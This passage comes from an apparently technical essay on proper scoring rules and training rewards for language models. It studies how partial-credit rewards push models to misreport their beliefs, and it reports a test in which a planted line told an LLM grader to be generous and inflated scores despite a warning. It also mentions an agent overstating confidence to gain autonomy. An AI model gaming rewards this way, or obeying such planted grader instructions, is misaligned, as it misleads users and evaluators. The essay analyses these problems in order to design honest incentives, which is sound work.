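The proper scores in his proof are bounded, treat truths and falsehoods symmetrically, and add up errors across propositions. Any such score penalizes a probability of 1/2 less than half as much as certainty in a falsehood, and the Brier score penalizes it a quarter as much. If the weather is in fact hot and rainy, "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy" are each one step from the truth. Proximity therefore implies that someone certain of "hot and dry" is at least as accurate as someone split evenly between the two. But the certain person is right about the heat and entirely wrong about the rain, for a total penalty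 of 1, while the divided person gives each a probability of 1/2, for a total of less than 1.

Proximity therefore fails if the heat and the rain carry any weight, and a similar calculation rules out weight on the complete answers or their negations. That leaves weight only on whether heat and rain go together, which both people get wrong. Proximity fails with that weighting too, because an even split between "hot and dry" and "cool and dry" is only half wrong about whether they go together, so it scores better than certainty in "hot and dry".

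This argument assumes that the weights don't depend on what the weather turns out to be. Oddie rules out weights that do by adding a second condition, that replacing one of someone's candidates with one closer to the truth must make her more accurate. He also notes that such weights don't guarantee a proper score. Unbounded scores also fail, because they make false certainties infinitely inaccurate and so can't rank them by closeness. He leaves open whether a proper score that doesn't add up errors could satisfy his conditions, but thinks it unlikely.

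### Dunn's and Schoenfield's replies

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, accepts the proof but rejects Proximity. He argues that someone who becomes certain of a false answer has overcommitted, even if it is the false answer nearest the truth. Accuracy involves giving high probability to truths and low probability to falsehoods, and certainty in a falsehood does badly on both counts. Suppose it will be rainy and windy. Under the Brier score, with equal weight on rain and wind, spreading belief evenly over the three false answers gets a penalty of 0.89 and certainty in "rainy but not windy" gets a penalty of 1, which Dunn thinks is the right ranking.

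Dunn himself proposes a proper score for each proposition, weighted by what people want to know. The weights determine what counts as close. Suppose the day turns out rainy and windy, and a forecaster gave that answer a probability of 0.1 and "only rainy", "only windy" and "neither" 0.3 each. She then rules out "neither" and scales up the rest, which raises her probability for rain from 0.4 to 0.57, and likewise for wind. Her forecast has improved if people care about rain and wind separately, but it has got worse if they care about whether the two come together, because her probability that both or neither will occur has fallen from 0.4 to 0.14. He adds that every proposition needs at least a small weight, or the score would ignore incoherent probabilities for the ones it leaves out.

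Schoenfield also rejects Proximity, but she replaces it with weaker conditions that proper scores can meet. Suppose two reports about the number of planets are identical except that they swap the probabilities of two numbers on the same side of the truth. She proves that the report with more probability on the number nearer the truth does better under a group of scores that includes the ranked probability score. She also shows that the Brier version depends only on the probability on the truth, the closeness of the rest to the truth, and how evenly the report spreads its belief over the false propositions that count.

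Proximity forbids the last of these. Suppose there are three planets. Certainty in four and an even split between two and four are both one planet off on average, but their ranked probability penalties are 1 and 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is half the average distance between two draws from the split report. Oddie's condition therefore rules out the term that stops people from gaining by claiming more certainty than they have.

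Schoenfield defends evenness on practical grounds. If people bet on their beliefs at unpredictable odds, someone who assigns probability *x* to a falsehood loses *x*²/2 on average. For a fixed total probability assigned to falsehoods, her average losses are smallest when she spreads it evenly among them.

The ranked probability score sometimes gives a larger penalty when belief moves closer to the truth. Suppose the true number of planets is three, and a report puts 0.91 on one, 0.01 on two, 0.05 on four and 0.03 on five. Swapping the 0.01 and the 0.03 moves 0.02 of belief from five planets to two, which is nearer the truth. But it also adds to the belief below three, where most of it already is, and the penalty rises from 1.68 to 1.72. Schoenfield shows that scoring the plain gaps instead of their squares would avoid such cases, but that is the average-distance score, under which the person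 with 0.9 on eight planets gains by misreporting.

The second drawback seems much worse for training. A model that loses 0.04 points in an odd case still has no reason to misreport, because it can't identify such cases in advance. But Oddie's argument is about what accuracy is, so someone who finds Proximity compelling can reply that a useful incentive needn't measure accuracy.

*Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) defends a combined measure that gives up Proximity, scores only the complete answers, and sets their weights once the truth is known. In the weather example, errors about the two nearest false answers carry no weight. Such weights can again favor the compromise answer. Suppose half the weight goes to the true answer and half to its opposite, and someone thinks "hot and rainy", "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy" are equally likely. Reporting those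 beliefs honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.259. Reporting 50% for "hot and rainy", which is close to both of the others, and 25% for each of them reduces the expected penalty to 0.250.

Schoenfield proved her results only for particular ways of measuring distance. McCutcheon (2023), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, showed that a strictly proper score can reward closeness for any finite set of answers and any symmetric distance between them. His method merges two answers into one, applies the logarithmic score to the shorter list, and repeats this for every pair. It then adds up the scores, giving closer pairs more weight, for example 1/(1 + distance). Probability on a near miss is penalized less because the merger that counts it as correct has a large weight. If the building opened in 1922 and a report gives that year 0.6, the penalty is 0.10 when the other 0.4 is on 1921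 and 0.31 when it is on 1912.

McCutcheon's score doesn't require a positive definite similarity, so it would work even with distances based on BLEU, once BLEU is averaged over the two directions of comparing a pair of answers. It requires the stated probabilities, not just a few sampled answers, and its penalty can be infinite when a report gives the true answer zero probability. McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded score could also work for every distance.

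## Training methods that reduce the incentive

Scoring the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers can reward closeness without favouring a misreport, but most people want an answer in ordinary words. Trainers can stop giving credit for near misses, or they can keep a detailed reward and apply it to the model's probabilities instead of its answer. Both approaches have drawbacks, usually a weaker training signal or a dependence on probabilities that may be poor.

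### Judging whether two answers mean the same

The simplest fix is to keep exact match but apply it to meaning rather than wording. A judge, usually another language model, reads the output and the reference and decides whether they give the same answer. The output earns 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, even if it is nearly correct.

This removes both faults of similarity rewards. "Food poisoning" no longer earns half credit when the answer is "lead poisoning", and a model that is 70% sure a shop opens on Sundays no longer scores higher by saying "closed" just because that wording is easier to predict. Gneiting's theorem applies to answers as it did to years.

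The guarantee assumes a perfect judge, but some errors are harmless. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers with probability *a* and every wrong answer with the same probability *e*. An answer with probability *P* of being right then has an expected reward of *e* + (*a* − *e*)*P*, so the most probable answer is still best as long as *a* exceeds *e*. The incentive to misreport can return when the judge is more lenient towards near misses than towards other wrong answers. In the first year example, if the judge wrongly accepts 1921 for 1922 (and the reverse) with probability *e* and makes no other errors, the expected reward for 1921 is 0.35 + 0.25*e*, the same formula as with partial credit. This is higher than the expected reward for 1912 when *e* is above 0.2. If the top two candidates were closer in probability, a much lower error rate would be enough.

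So a trainer needs to know how often a judge accepts answers that are wrong but close, and how that compares with its other errors. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring text, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Language-model judges agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting a text without adding information could raise the scores they gave. Those judges graded quality instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on equivalence, so the result doesn't measure *e*. It does show that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about how it will score outputs that training has optimised.

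Exact match also lacks a training signal on hard questions, which is what made partial credit attractive. One compromise is to start with partial credit and switch to exact match once the model answers correctly often enough. At a 10% success rate, 57% of groups of eight answers contain both a right and a wrong one, which is probably enough for training.

Switching from half credit to exact match corrects the incentive from then on, but the model may keep giving the answers it learned under half credit. Half credit favours 1921 over 1912 by 0.075, while exact match favours 1912 by only 0.05. If the first phase has reduced 1912 to 1% of the model's attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it, and it will be right in fewer than half of those. Trainers who use such a schedule should switch early, before the answers they want become rare. They should also test the finished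 model on questions where the two rewards favour different answers, because its overall accuracy could look fine even if it still gives the answers that half credit favoured.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Exact-match scoring still rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks should change how they score answers, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the leading benchmarks rewarding guesses. They propose including a confidence target in each question, with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% sure, and a stated penalty for mistakes. A grading rule that the model can read is called an open rubric. United Nations University compares the approach to older versions of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, which deducted points for wrong answers.

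For a target of *t*, the right penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p*, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. With a target of 50% the penalty is 1, so a model that is 40% sure of 1912 expects −0.20 from answering and does better to abstain.

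This works because every wrong answer carries the same penalty. Combining it with partial credit gives a quite different result. Suppose the grader keeps the half credit for a near miss and deducts 1 only for answers more than two years out:

| Answer | Near misses count as errors | Near misses earn 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1921 | −0.30 | 0.075 |
| 1922 | −0.50 | 0.025 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

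The model now does best by answering 1921, although it is only 35% sure of that year and the target was 50%. The penalty has also widened the lead of 1921 over 1912 from 0.075 to 0.275, because 1912 is far from the other candidates and so risks the full penalty more often. A larger penalty would make abstaining best here, but it wouldn't help in the second year example, where 1922 is a near miss whichever year is right and so always earns 0.6. Penalising errors discourages guessing, but it discourages compromise answers only if near misses also count as errors.

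Disclosing a partial-credit rule can change whether an answer is honest. If the question says that an answer within two years gets half marks, 1921 is an honest reply for anyone who has read that rule. But people who ask when a building opened will rarely include a marking scheme.

Models may not follow a stated rule. The models in Moon's test barely adjusted to the threshold in their prompt, though training under many different stated rules might work better. Such training could stall on hard questions. If the model's chance of being right is below the threshold on nearly every question, its best policy is to always abstain. Once it abstains on every attempt in a group, the rewards are all 0 and GRPO provides no learning signal. Trainers could avoid this by starting with a low threshold and raising it as the model improves.

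### Several answers, each with a confidence

A model that can't settle on one answer could give several and say how likely each is. RLCR, which rewards one answer with an honest confidence, extends to this case. Puri and colleagues call their version Multi-Answer RL. The model writes a fixed number *K* of different answers after a single stretch of reasoning, and states a confidence *q* for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty:

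Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. A separate format reward enforces distinct answers and, for questions with one correct answer, confidences that add up to no more than 1.

With honest confidences, an answer with probability *p* contributes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average. This always rises with *p*, so the best report is the *K* most probable answers with their true probabilities. In the second year example with *K* = 2, listing 1920 and 1924 at 50% each earns 0.75. Replacing either with 1922 at 0% lowers the reward to 0.375, so the model no longer gains from giving the compromise answer. It doesn't gain from padding either, because it can't choose the length of the list and has to say which entries it doubts. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so a user who wants one answer should take the one with the highest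 confidence, which may not be the first.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with *K* = 3 on three kinds of task. In DDXPlus, the model is given a patient's symptoms, and several plausible diagnoses count as correct. The modified HotpotQA again leaves out paragraphs needed to answer. In MBPP, the model writes short programs, which the grader checks by running tests. The table compares ordinary RLCR with the multi-answer version. The token counts are for three answers, which the single-answer model produces by answering three times.

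| Task | Accuracy of top answer | Calibration error of top answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 518 → 251 |

The multi-answer models found more correct answers per set on all three tasks, but accuracy on the top diagnosis fell by 12 points. Simply asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses lowered that accuracy further, to 32%. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from the format, and training recovered some of it. The multi-answer model saves tokens only when the user wants three answers. On DDXPlus, the single-answer model takes about 460 tokens to give one answer, slightly fewer than the 510 for the set.

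On HotpotQA, calibration got worse, although the reward favours honest confidences. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. An honest report would have left most of the probability unassigned. Training could in principle have corrected this, but the model didn't try lower totals often enough.

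The reward was highest for accurate probabilities, but the model still didn't learn to report them. A rough calculation suggests why the correction was slow. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being right and the model states 33% for each, the excess penalty is about 0.06, while finding a correct answer is worth a whole point.

### Turning text into probabilities

A long answer rarely comes down to a list of candidates. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, extend proper scoring to free text by having a language model translate the text into probabilities first. The method has four steps:

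1. A language model reads a set of reference texts on similar tasks and summarises them as a list of points on which a text could agree or disagree.
2. It reads the reference for the task at hand and marks each point true or false.
3. It reads the answer and records what the answer says about each point, including "don't know".
4. An ordinary program applies a proper scoring rule to each point and combines the scores.

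The language model never decides how good the answer is. It only reads, and the formula in the last step sets the incentive.

In the rubric example, this method removes the reason to pair a bacterial diagnosis with the treatment for a viral illness. An answer that gives a 60% chance that the patient's illness is bacterial and a 40% chance that rest is the right treatment accurately reports the model's beliefs, and using a proper score for each point makes that answer the best one. The answer still doesn't show that the two can't both be true, because each point is scored separately.

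Honesty is optimal if the language model extracts the writer's probabilities perfectly. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, limits how much a writer can gain by misreporting when it doesn't. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the largest error in the extracted probabilities averages no more than ε, whatever the writer means to convey, then no misreport can score more than 2ε above an honest answer. Errors in the first step don't give the writer a reason to misreport, since they change only which points the answer is scored on.

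The bound limits the gain from misreporting, but the misreport itself can still be large. With ε at 0.05, the permitted gain is 0.10. A quadratic score penalizes a report by the square of its distance from the belief, so in the worst case reading errors could offset the penalty for a report that is 32 percentage points off.

Wu and Hartline tested the method on peer grading, where students review one another's homework and an instructor's review serves as the reference. They simplified the third step so that a review can only agree, disagree or express no view. Their scoring rule for a single point, which Wu sets out in full, rewards surprising claims that turn out to be right. Suppose that 20% of submissions get a certain step wrong. The scores are then:

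| Review | If the step is wrong | If the step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the step wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Calls the step right | 0 | 0.625 |
| Expresses no view | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who knows the answer does best by giving it, and one who knows only the 20% base rate can't average more than 0.5. But a reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the step is wrong averages 0.56 by calling it wrong and 0.44 by calling it right. Under this rule, a reviewer's answer reveals only whether their belief is above or below the base rate. Wu and Hartline avoid the problem by assuming that reviewers either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the base rate. That assumption fits their data but not a language model that is 30% sure, so anyone training a model this way would need the version that extracts degrees of confidence from the text.

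The data came from three university classes with 23, 24 and 12 reviewers. The most consistent of four ways to combine the scores had rank correlations of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63 with the instructor's marks for the reviews. GPT-4's direct grades for the reviews had correlations of 0.84, 0.73 and 0.43. The scoring rule agreed better with the students' overall course grades than direct grading did in every class, though with so few students these differences are uncertain. Direct grading was also easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a line to each review telling the grader to be slightly generous, scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite a warning in the prompt about such tricks.

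The formula gives honest answers the best score, but it doesn't necessarily reward what an instructor cares about. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching among proper rules for the one that comes closest to a given set of marks. On individual reviews from the two larger classes, Wu reports a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.29 for the earlier rule with plain averaging. Some of this gain may have little to do with the reviews, because on some points the fitted score depends almost entirely on the homework rather than on what the reviewer wrote.

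These experiments scored people's reviews. Wu and Hartline suggest that the rules could improve language-model training but don't test this. Using them in training would require similar questions from which to estimate the base rates, and several language-model calls for every attempt.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A trainer with access to the model's own probabilities can score them directly. After the model reasons about the question, the trainer computes the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, without waiting for the model to produce it. The logarithm of that probability is a strictly proper score. For the belief in the first year example, the honest probabilities give an average score of −1.08, while putting 90% on 1921 and 5% on each of the other years gives −1.98.

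It is essential to reward the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. Rewarding the probability itself would be the linear score again, which removes the reason to choose a compromise answer but rewards the model for reporting certainty in 1912.

Either version helps with hard questions. If a line of reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer from 1% to 5%, the logarithm rises by 1.6, even though two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would still contain no correct answer. The trainer therefore gets a graded signal from failures without rewarding near misses, because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true answer. A model gets no credit for putting the rest on a neighbouring year.

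The score also discourages reasoning that commits too early. Suppose a model believes the answer is 1912, 1921 or 1922 with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If its reasoning settles on the years in those proportions over many attempts, and each time the model puts 98% on the chosen year and 1% on each of the others, its expected score is −3.02. If its reasoning leaves the probabilities at 40%, 35% and 25%, its expected score is −1.08.

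Differences in wording cause fewer problems for the logarithmic score than for similarity rewards. The probability of a reference text is the probability of its answer times the probability of that wording given the answer, so the logarithm splits into two terms, and a model maximizes the expected value of each by reporting its true beliefs. But Wu and Hartline point out that for open-ended text, supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same logarithmic score, ranks "I don't know" below wrong answers because reference texts rarely contain it. A model trained this way has no incentive to put its doubt into words. Its probabilities still reflect the doubt, but a user who reads one sampled answer doesn't see them.

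Xu and colleagues describe a variant that scores the words a user would read. A separate, fixed language model reads the answer and then predicts the reference. The score is the logarithm of how much the answer raised the reference's probability:

log *p*(reference | answer) − log *p*(reference).

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, so this is a logarithmic score for the beliefs that the answer gives its reader. If the reader takes stated probabilities at face value, the best report in the first year example is the full list with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%.

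If the model may give only a year and nothing else, the reader's interpretation can restore the incentive to misreport. Suppose that on seeing "1912" the reader puts 80% on 1912 and 10% on each of the other two years, but on seeing "1921" the reader allows for a small error and puts 60% on 1921, 30% on 1922 and 10% on 1912. Then "1921" has an expected score of −1.40 and "1912" has −1.47, because the reader's allowance for small errors acts as partial credit.

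Scores of this family are meant to measure how much information an answer shares with the reference. Rewriting an answer without learning anything new about the question can't increase that information. In practice, a language model only estimates it. If the estimate is never off by more than ε on average for any kind of rewriting, no rewriting can gain more than 2ε. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition because it has to hold for odd, manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones, so they tested it with changes such as padding, rephrasing, hedging every claim and exaggerating every claim. The information-based scores were much more robust to these changes than language-model judges were.

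A non-logarithmic score did best overall. It measures whether the answer supports each statement in the reference, then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated reference. The subtraction removes any credit for generic filler, but a yes-or-no judgement of support can't distinguish "1912, 40%" from "1912, 90%". The score may also favour vague answers. "Between 1910 and 1925" makes all three candidate years more likely than they were, and if the language model counts that as support, the answer gets full credit whichever year is right. The experiments tested only whether the score resists manipulation, not whether it rewards honest reporting of beliefs, and they tested it on finished texts, not in training.

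### Choosing the answer after training

Partial credit often reflects a real preference, since a traveller loses less from a map pin that is 2 km out than from one that is 200 km out. But if that preference is built into the training reward, the model learns the same compromise for every user. The alternative is to train the model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, and to wait until someone needs an answer before weighing how much each possible error would matter to them.

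In Wu's example, salting a road needlessly costs 10 and leaving it unsalted when it freezes costs 100, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of a freeze is above about 9%. A planner who knows only that roads freeze on 8% of days never salts, and loses 7.96 a day on average. If a forecaster instead gives probabilities of 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% and 15.9% equally often, salting on the two higher ones cuts the average loss to 5.69. A second town, where needless salting costs 20, has a threshold of about 17% and would never salt on these forecasts. Both towns can use the same forecaster, but if it had been rewarded for one town's savings, it would have had no reason to distinguish 10.6% from 15.9%, because the first town salts in both cases and the second in neither.

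For the first year example, a short program can take the model's three probabilities and return the year that best suits the user's purpose. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding again, but with a loss function based on the user's purpose instead of a similarity measure. The calculation can be inspected, and the program can label its result, for example as "within two years of 1921, with 60% probability". The model doesn't have to state anything it doesn't believe, and the trainer can still use a graded reward, such as a kernel score.

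The main weakness of this approach is that the model's probabilities may be inaccurate. In the first year example, 1912 leads 1921 by five percentage points, so small calibration errors would change which year the program names. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar questions and the multi-answer model's on HotpotQA were several times larger than that gap, and errors of that size could easily leave a user worse off than a compromise answer would have. For open-ended text, someone also has to specify the possible answers and how harmful each would be if wrong, which is harder for a medical consultation than for a map. The reward must also stay independent of the program's decision throughout training. Otherwise the model can again gain by misreporting its probabilities, as an agent does when stating high confidence earns it autonomy.

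### When there is no reference answer

All these methods need a correct answer to compare with. Peer prediction, a field of economics, studies how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Its methods compare the reports with one another. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses one such method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as the reward in GRPO to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

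The model attempts a question several times, each time giving an answer and predicting what share of the attempts will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share (a geometric mean), and a second term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose six of eight attempts say "true" and two say "false", and the average predictions were 90% for "true" and 8% for "false". "False" scores ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 and "true" scores ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer tends to be more common than the group predicts.

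On true-or-false questions, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers, but it took considerably more computing than methods that use them.

It is less clear why the method works than that it does. The proof that honesty earns more reward assumes that the attempts behave like independent, rational respondents, and it holds in the limit of very large groups. A related reward that doesn't use the predictions also reduced sycophancy. Two others, which also make honesty an equilibrium but don't give rarer answers more reward, did not reduce it. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers causes the reduction.

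Peer prediction uses no answer key, so it cannot give credit for near misses, and its reward gives the model no incentive to move its answer towards 1922. But the method treats the model's own belief as the truth. If the model wrongly believes that a building opened in 1912, peer prediction can encourage it to say so and cannot correct the mistake.

### Matching the method to the reward

The choice of remedy depends mainly on what the original reward gave credit for. Two rows of the table use remedies described earlier, which are scoring a rubric's criteria in groups and penalising a hedge only where the evidence is conclusive.

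| Original reward | Method that fits | Main cost or remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording, one correct answer | Equivalence judge | Little signal on hard questions; leniency towards near misses |
| Similar wording, many acceptable texts | Logarithm of the reference's probability | Users see one sampled answer and not the doubt behind it |
| Distance or image overlap | Kernel score in training, user's costs afterwards | Depends on good probabilities |
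| List overlap | Fixed number of answers with a confidence for each | Top answer can be less accurate |
| Rubric that adds up points | Criteria in groups, or a proper score for each point | Conflicts between groups; errors in reading the text |
| Penalty for hedging | Penalty only where the evidence is clear, or stated confidences | The judge may see more clearly than the model |
| Exact match that encourages guessing | Stated penalty for errors, or RLCR | Too much abstention; weak calibration on unfamiliar questions |
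| No reference answer | Peer prediction | Can't correct a mistaken belief |
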